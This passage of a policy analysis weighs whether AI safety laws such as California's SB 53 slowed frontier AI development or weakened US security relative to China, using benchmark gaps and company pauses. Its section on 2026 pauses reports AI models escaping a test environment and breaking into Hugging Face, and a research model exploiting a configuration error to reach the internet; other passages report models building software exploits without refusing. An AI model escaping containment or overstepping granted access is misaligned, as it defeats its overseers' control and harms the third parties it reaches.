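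This calculation assumes that progress would have continued at its old pace without the rules, but it might have sped up. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed internal data at Anthropic for 11 weeks. It estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research but called that figure very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

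The finding is hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR also warned that the index it used covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the gain. But Epoch's public scores also show acceleration. The top score among Anthropic's released models rose by about 13 points a year between February 2024 and September 2025, and by about 22 a year from then until June 2026.

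Anthropic, which has the full set of duties under SB 53, sped up during the law's first year. That is very hard to reconcile with the law being crippling, but the law could still have slowed Anthropic moderately. If AI assistance alone would have made Anthropic 2.1 times as fast and the law had reduced that speed by a tenth, METR would have measured about 1.9.

Rapid progress can also cause regulation, so simply comparing dates can understate how much rules slow development. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 surprised European policymakers and led them to add a separate track for general-purpose models to the AI Act, according to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024). If legislators tend to act when AI is advancing quickly, rules and fast progress will appear together even if the rules slow development somewhat.

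The comparison also tests only light rules. SB 53 gives nobody the power to hold back a model, and the European Commission couldn't enforce the EU duties until August 2026, a month before Epoch's data end. There is little reason to expect paperwork alone to move the index. SB 1047 would have required developers to assess a model's risk of critical harm before releasing it, and would have barred the release if that risk was unreasonable. These requirements could have delayed a finished model by weeks. A year under SB 53 doesn't show how long such delays would last, or whether stricter rules would slow development.

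### The pauses of 2026

Some frontier development did stop in 2026, and the companies involved have said why.

| Company | What it held back | For how long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning for its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | A break-in by its own models, and signs that a coming model had dangerous hacking skills |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model had reached the internet |
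| OpenAI, autumn | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Not stated | More time to meet its own safety standards |
| Anthropic | Pre-training of new frontier models | Six weeks | Not a response to any safety incident |

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for doing them well. OpenAI announced the August pause after its models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also had preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI told reporters that the new measures were part of a broader tightening of standards and not simply a reaction to the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

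OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold during the pause, but smaller training runs and evaluations continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI wrote that securing its research systems had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but its announcement doesn't mention any law.

The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI then set teams of AI agents to break out of its restricted environments and fixed the previously unknown flaws the agents found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. In November,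 OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledged that its new internal requirements "slow the pace of model releases" and gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company had held back.

Anthropic's delay concerned pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. The company said it had decided on the delay independently of any safety incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. This doesn't explain why it chose to delay. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that the company often gave up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Anthropic sometimes does this, but at other times doesn't or has no choice.

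None of these statements attributes a pause to a statute. OpenAI cited its own safety findings, and it had no obvious reason to hide a legal cause. But it was asking for stronger legislation in 2026, so it had little to gain from complaining about the law.

SB 53 could still have partly influenced OpenAI's decisions, because it requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Since the start of 2026, a developer that ignores a threshold in its own policy has risked a fine as well as embarrassment. But OpenAI said in August that it needed to go beyond its existing framework, which suggests that it wasn't just doing the minimum to avoid a penalty.

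Pauses this short would also have little effect on the index. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in total. At a growth rate of 14 points a year, they would have lowered the record by about one point if they had stopped all progress at the frontier, which they didn't. On the same assumption, Anthropic's six weeks would have lowered it by about 1.6 points. Both effects are smaller than the margin of error on Fable 5's score, so someone looking only at the index would have missed delays of the same length caused by a law if no company had announced them.

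OpenAI's experience is better evidence of the burden a strict rule would impose than SB 53's first year is. If a law had required every developer to isolate and monitor its training runs as OpenAI now does, a developer starting from OpenAI's position in July might have lost several weeks and had to pay for extra computing power. One that already had these safeguards would have lost much less. OpenAI says its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage because it couldn't know whether other laboratories were applying comparable standards. A common rule would reduce that disadvantage by slowing careless rivals too, but it wouldn't remove the delay.

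### Estimating the effect of an AI law

The best measurements of how regulation affects innovation come from studies of the GDPR and French labour law. There may not yet be a comparable estimate for SB 53 or the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. GovAI's count of late releases comes closest, but it can't measure a delay that affects every country equally.

Economists could compare venture funding in Europe and America after August 2025, as Jia and colleagues did for the GDPR. But the AI Act also applies to American developers that sell in Europe, so some of the American group would be subject to the law too. Most European start-ups don't train general-purpose models, and the duties for high-risk systems that worried them haven't started. A fall in European funding could therefore reflect fear of those duties, but not the cost of complying with them.

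Share prices react faster. An event study compares a company's return around a piece of news with the return one would expect from the rest of the market that day. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 is an obvious candidate. He announced it on Sunday 29 September 2024, so investors could first respond on the Monday. But prices move only to the extent that news is a surprise:

price change after a veto = harm expected from the law × chance investors had given that it would pass

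Suppose investors thought SB 1047 would reduce Alphabet's value by 0.5% and had a 40% chance of becoming law. The veto would then have raised the share price by 0.2%, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary daily movements. OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares at the time, and Alphabet and Microsoft earned most of their money from products other than AI. The study of Italian share prices by Bertomeu and colleagues concerned a privacy order, so it doesn't provide the missing evidence on safety regulation.

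Surveys of managers are cheaper, but the existing ones have weaknesses that a larger sample wouldn't fix. The US Chamber of Commerce and appliedAI both asked businesses what they would do, and both probably heard more from people who already disliked the rules. A researcher could avoid that bias by giving a summary of an AI law to a random half of a group of managers and comparing the two halves' plans for adopting AI. The managers would still be making those plans minutes after reading a summary, without advice from a lawyer or pressure from a competitor. The results would also be more relevant to laws like Colorado's than to SB 53, which puts no duties on most of these managers.

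### The forecast that SB 1047 would end open-weight releases

Opponents of SB 1047 feared more specifically that it would end open-weight models, and their reasoning was partly sound. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train its safeguards away, and the developer can't take the model back. A developer required to show that its model posed no unreasonable risk of critical harm would have found this much harder for an open-weight model than for one it ran on its own computers.

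The bill's requirement that developers be able to shut down a model raised a similar problem. No open-weight developer could have complied if the requirement extended to copies on other people's machines, but it would have been a minor obstacle if it covered only the copies a developer controlled.

But under the bill's compute and cost thresholds, developers could still have released smaller open-weight models without any of these duties. It would have been reasonable to predict that the bill might stop American companies from releasing the weights of their very largest models.

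The forecast is rated "condition not met" because Newsom vetoed the bill, so the open-weight models released since then don't prove it wrong. They do count against the broader claim that any state safety law would drive open-weight models out. Google's Gemma 4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra both came out in the first half of 2026, while SB 53 was in force. Neither is near the frontier; Nemotron scored 143 on Epoch's index five days before Fable 5 scored 162.5. These releases therefore don't show how SB 53 affects a developer deciding whether to publish the weights of its best model.

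In Epoch's data, Meta's largest open-weight model in July 2024, Llama 3.1-405B, was about one point behind the best model of any kind. By April 2025, Meta's new open-weight model, Llama 4 Maverick, was nearly 12 points behind. Neither SB 53 nor the EU's duties for general-purpose models applied during those nine months. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, its opponents would probably have blamed the law for Meta falling behind, and the forecast could easily have seemed correct.

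## Claims that safety rules weaken national security

A slowdown too small to see in capability scores could still matter if a rival country is only a few months behind. Critics argue that safety rules hold back American developers while Chinese ones catch up, and that state laws disrupt federal security work. A less common worry is that the documents developers must publish will help adversaries.

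### Who made the arguments

In his March 2026 post, David Sacks argued that fifty state regimes threatened the US lead in AI. OpenAI had made a milder argument in its August 2024 letter against SB 1047, writing that a clear federal framework would help the country keep its advantage over China. OpenAI was asking for federal rules in place of state ones, so its letter doesn't support the view that every safety rule helps China. OpenAI also cited Nancy Pelosi and other Californian members of Congress, but by its account they warned about harm to innovation and the American AI industry, not to security.

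In its letter, OpenAI said the National Security Council, the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies were better equipped than a state to handle threats such as chemical, biological and nuclear attacks. It warned that states would "dilute the already limited expertise across agencies" if they competed for the same scarce specialists. A day later, the US Chamber of Commerce told Governor Newsom in *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) that the bill "would duplicate the federal efforts".

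Neither letter claims that published safety documents help adversaries. In its letter, the Chamber praises access to model weights because it lets people find and patch flaws quickly. That view is hard to reconcile with a security objection to publishing a safety framework, which reveals much less than the weights do. But California's legislators took the concern seriously enough to write exceptions for it into SB 53.

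Each argument predicts something that people could observe:

| Argument | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Rules let China catch up | The gap between the best American and Chinese models narrows after a rule takes effect, by more than it would have without the rule |
| Published documents help adversaries | An attack or a copied technique that relied on something a developer published only because the law required it |
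| State rules disrupt federal work | Federal testing that stops, shrinks or loses staff because of a state law |

### How far behind the other models are

Many estimates measure the gap between the best closed models and open-weight ones, which readers often mistake for the gap with China. A model is open-weight because of how its developer releases it, wherever that developer is based. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max is Chinese but available only through an online service, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is American and open-weight. The leading open-weight models of 2026 have mostly been Chinese, so this year's open-weight gap is a fair guide to the gap with China. The open-weight gap was a poor guide in 2024, when Meta's Llama 3.1, an American open-weight model, was close to the frontier.

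That probably helps explain why Epoch AI found that Chinese models have been seven months behind on average since 2023, but estimated that open-weight models were three months behind. The other main estimates come from two government bodies that test models, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

| Measured by | Models behind the frontier | Period | Gap |
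|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese, general ability | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight, general ability | Up to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight, general ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, general ability | June 2026 | About 6 months |
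| AISI | Open-weight, hacking | January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Open-weight, hacking | April to June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

A lag in months is roughly the time since closed models first reached a similar score. For example, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index in April 2026, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5. Epoch AI also gives this year's average gap as 8 points, which is almost seven months of progress at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year. A writer could therefore use the same source to claim a lead longer than four months.

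The choice of tests matters even more. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about two months behind on the results its developer published. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, it was five months behind on short hacking tasks. CAISI put it eight months behind overall. CAISI's method treats models like students sitting an exam, giving each model an ability and each task a difficulty:

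chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. Every 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were more than twelve times as high.

CAISI committed to its tests in advance and included some that developers can't see. On PortBench, a private test of moving software from one programming language to another, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44%. The gap was smaller on a public set of hard science questions, where GPT-5.5 scored 96% and DeepSeek 90%. Developers can tune a model to public tests, sometimes without meaning to. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. CAISI has a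 federal mandate to advance American leadership in AI, so it may welcome a large gap, but committing to the tests in advance limited its ability to pick ones that would show it.

A single test can badly misrepresent how close Chinese AI models are to American ones. In July 2026 a new Chinese model, Kimi K3, beat the best American models in a test of building the visible part of websites. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) concluded that it had "all but erased" the American lead. A week after K3's release, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind in hacking, which is surely more relevant to national security than web design. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, against 28.5 for the leading American models. In 41 attempts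 to exploit software flaws, it never managed to run its own code on the target, while the leading models did so in about 20.

### The gap before and after SB 53

DeepSeek narrowed the American lead in AI before any American frontier safety law could have helped it. The first binding law of that kind, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese reasoning model that convinced many people the lead was small, came out on 20 January 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes it as rivalling OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. OpenAI had released o1 five weeks before R1, after a preview in September. The closest thing to a binding American rule when R1 came out was President Biden's 2023 executive order, which called for developers of the largest models to report to the government.

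The gap with China also varied between four and 14 months before SB 53 took effect. Because it already varied that much, nobody could confidently attribute a later change of one or two months to the law.

The changes since January are mixed. The average open-weight lag in general ability rose from three months to four, though the two estimates use different editions of Epoch's index. In hacking, AISI found that the lag had shrunk from 6–10 months to 4–7. Epoch AI then measured 6–7 months in October, using its own tests. A prediction that SB 53 would quickly hand the lead to China has not come true, but these numbers can't rule out a modest loss.

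AISI's figures are also backward-looking, since they measure how long ago closed models had the abilities that open models have now. AISI warned that open models might not match the big jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

Several other causes affect the gap:

- **Chip export controls.** The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China. On Epoch's estimates, GPT-5 used about 11 times as much computing power in training as Kimi K2.5, although the GPT-5 figure is speculative. By holding Chinese developers back, the controls could hide a loss that safety rules had caused.
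- **Model copying.** In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one. The security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 may be an illegal distillation of two American models, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Nobody has proved this, and GLM's developer, Z.ai, didn't respond to Axios.
- **Unreleased models.** Anthropic first limited Mythos to vetted partners, and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Comparisons of public models may therefore understate the American lead.

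Copying also complicates the critics' reasoning. If Chinese developers learn from American models, a law that delayed an American release by a month would delay the copies too, and the gap might hardly change. Copying may also reproduce some skills better than others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible reason for K3's weak results in hacking.

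The critics are right that SB 53 treats American and Chinese developers unequally in practice. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train, about a seventeenth of the law's threshold. Its speculative figure for GPT-5 is also below the threshold, but much closer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives Z.ai's 2025 revenue as $105 million, far short of the $500 million above which the law's heavier duties apply. A company like Z.ai could serve Californians without doing most of the work the law requires of OpenAI.

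### What China requires

China regulates its AI developers, though people who warn about China catching up often assume it doesn't. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have applied since August 2023 to companies that offer these services to the Chinese public. Providers must obtain their training data lawfully, keep banned content out of answers and uphold "core socialist values". Providers of services that could influence public opinion, which include most chatbots, must also carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. In practice, regulators treat registration as permission to launch, whereas SB 53 gives no official the power to approve launches. Since September 2025, China has also required labels on AI-generated content.

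Unlike California's, these rules mainly protect the state's control over information. They exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public in China. They don't seem to have produced the safeguards American officials care about most. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions much more often than American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

Still, Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier while following a stricter launch procedure than California's. This is evidence against the idea that any rule on releases will cripple a country's AI industry. It is weaker evidence of how burdensome SB 53 is, because checking a chatbot for banned political content is very different from assessing whether it could help build a weapon.

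### Why a small delay could still matter

The best version of the argument about China needs only a small effect. If a rule delays American models and leaves Chinese ones alone:

share of the lead lost = delay ÷ lead

A one-month delay would cut a four-month lead by a quarter, or an eight-month lead by an eighth. No existing measure of the gap is precise enough to detect a one-month change, since AISI's latest range is three months wide.

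A month could be valuable. AISI treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare by using the best closed models to find weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. Axios reported that the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned in April that AI able to cripple governments and businesses was months away. Someone who believes that warning has good reason to care about losing even three weeks.

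But the critics still have to show that a rule causes a delay and that the delay affects security. Delaying a model's public release wouldn't necessarily delay the government's access to it. For example, CAISI's tests in 2026 included Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not offered to the general public. A delay in training would be more serious, because nobody, including the government, would have the model.

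### Whether published documents help adversaries

Revealing technical details can help attackers. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The model could work out each flaw from its public fix, which users had not yet received.

A safety framework is much less specific than a software fix. It might explain how a company decides that a model is too dangerous to release, without explaining how to break into the company. An incident report describing a weakness that the developer hadn't yet repaired would be riskier.

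SB 53 lets developers black out parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as that is safe, and keep the full version for five years. This summary relies on an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) of the bill as it stood in September 2025, shortly before Newsom signed it.

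The state's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of the risks from internal models, and the law exempts both from disclosure under California's public records act. The office must also restrict the risk summaries to staff who need the information. Officials must weigh national security before passing on an incident report. The office's yearly summary of incidents, first due by January 2027, must be anonymised and leave out anything that would endanger national security.

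In principle, these exceptions address most of the argument, but someone could still hack the Office of Emergency Services, which will hold sensitive reports from several developers. Similar offices in New York and Illinois would add to that risk. Developers might also redact too much, which would protect secrets but make the documents less useful to the public.

There is little evidence about what has happened in practice. AISI and CAISI did not trace any of the Chinese progress they measured to a document published under SB 53, but they weren't testing for that, and a developer might never learn that a rival had used its framework. Any harm from SB 53 would also have to come from material that developers weren't already publishing. Developers released system cards before the law, and AISI and CAISI publish detailed results about which models can carry out which kinds of attack.

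### Whether state laws disrupt federal work

OpenAI's warning about scarce experts was about SB 1047, which would have created a Board of Frontier Models to help oversee developers. Newsom vetoed the bill, so the verdict is **condition not met**. SB 53 did not create such a board, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. As enacted, SB 53 also lets the state accept reporting under suitable federal rules instead of requiring separate incident reports, which addresses part of the Chamber's complaint about duplication.

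Neither letter gave an example of a state law disrupting federal security work, and CAISI's reports from SB 53's first year don't describe one. That July, CAISI published a study of GLM-5.2 and, with AISI, a preliminary study of Kimi K3, only seven days after that model came out. For the GLM-5.2 study, it tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with some of their safeguards switched off. Those versions aren't available to the public, so Anthropic and OpenAI must have cooperated with a federal agency while they were subject to California's law.

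This makes a serious disruption unlikely, but CAISI might have done more if none of its potential recruits had gone to work for a state. Researchers could find out by counting how many AI specialists the state offices hire and how many of them leave federal jobs. The concern will become more reasonable if ten or twenty states set up their own offices.

### Whether safety rules protect the lead

Supporters of safety rules argue that the rules strengthen national security by keeping models away from thieves and criminals. Their reasoning about theft is sound. A rival that stole the weights of the best American model would erase the lead in that model at once, whereas a delay would only shorten it. Suppose the lead is six months, and better security cuts the chance of such a theft this year from 20% to 10%. That saves 0.6 months of lead on average, slightly more than a two-week delay would lose.

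Those percentages are invented, and nobody has shown that SB 53 prevents thefts. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a large developer's framework must cover how it protects unreleased weights, but the law sets no minimum standard. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, but stealing a model's weights counts as one only if the theft leads to death or injury. If a foreign government quietly copied a model and hurt nobody with it, the theft alone wouldn't trigger a report to California. Legislators narrowed the definitions of several kinds of incident in this way to meet opponents' objections. Better protection of the weights also wouldn't stop distillation, which requires only the model's answers.

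The evidence on misuse is somewhat better. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved building attacks on software, and it never refused. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting such work either. American developers can monitor their closed models and ban users, so misusing those models is harder. But they were already doing this before SB 53, so that difference isn't evidence that the law helps.

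The protection is also temporary. A criminal whom OpenAI bans can wait for an open-weight model with similar abilities, which takes four to seven months according to AISI's latest figures. California's law can't lengthen that wait if the developer is in Beijing and its model falls below the law's thresholds.
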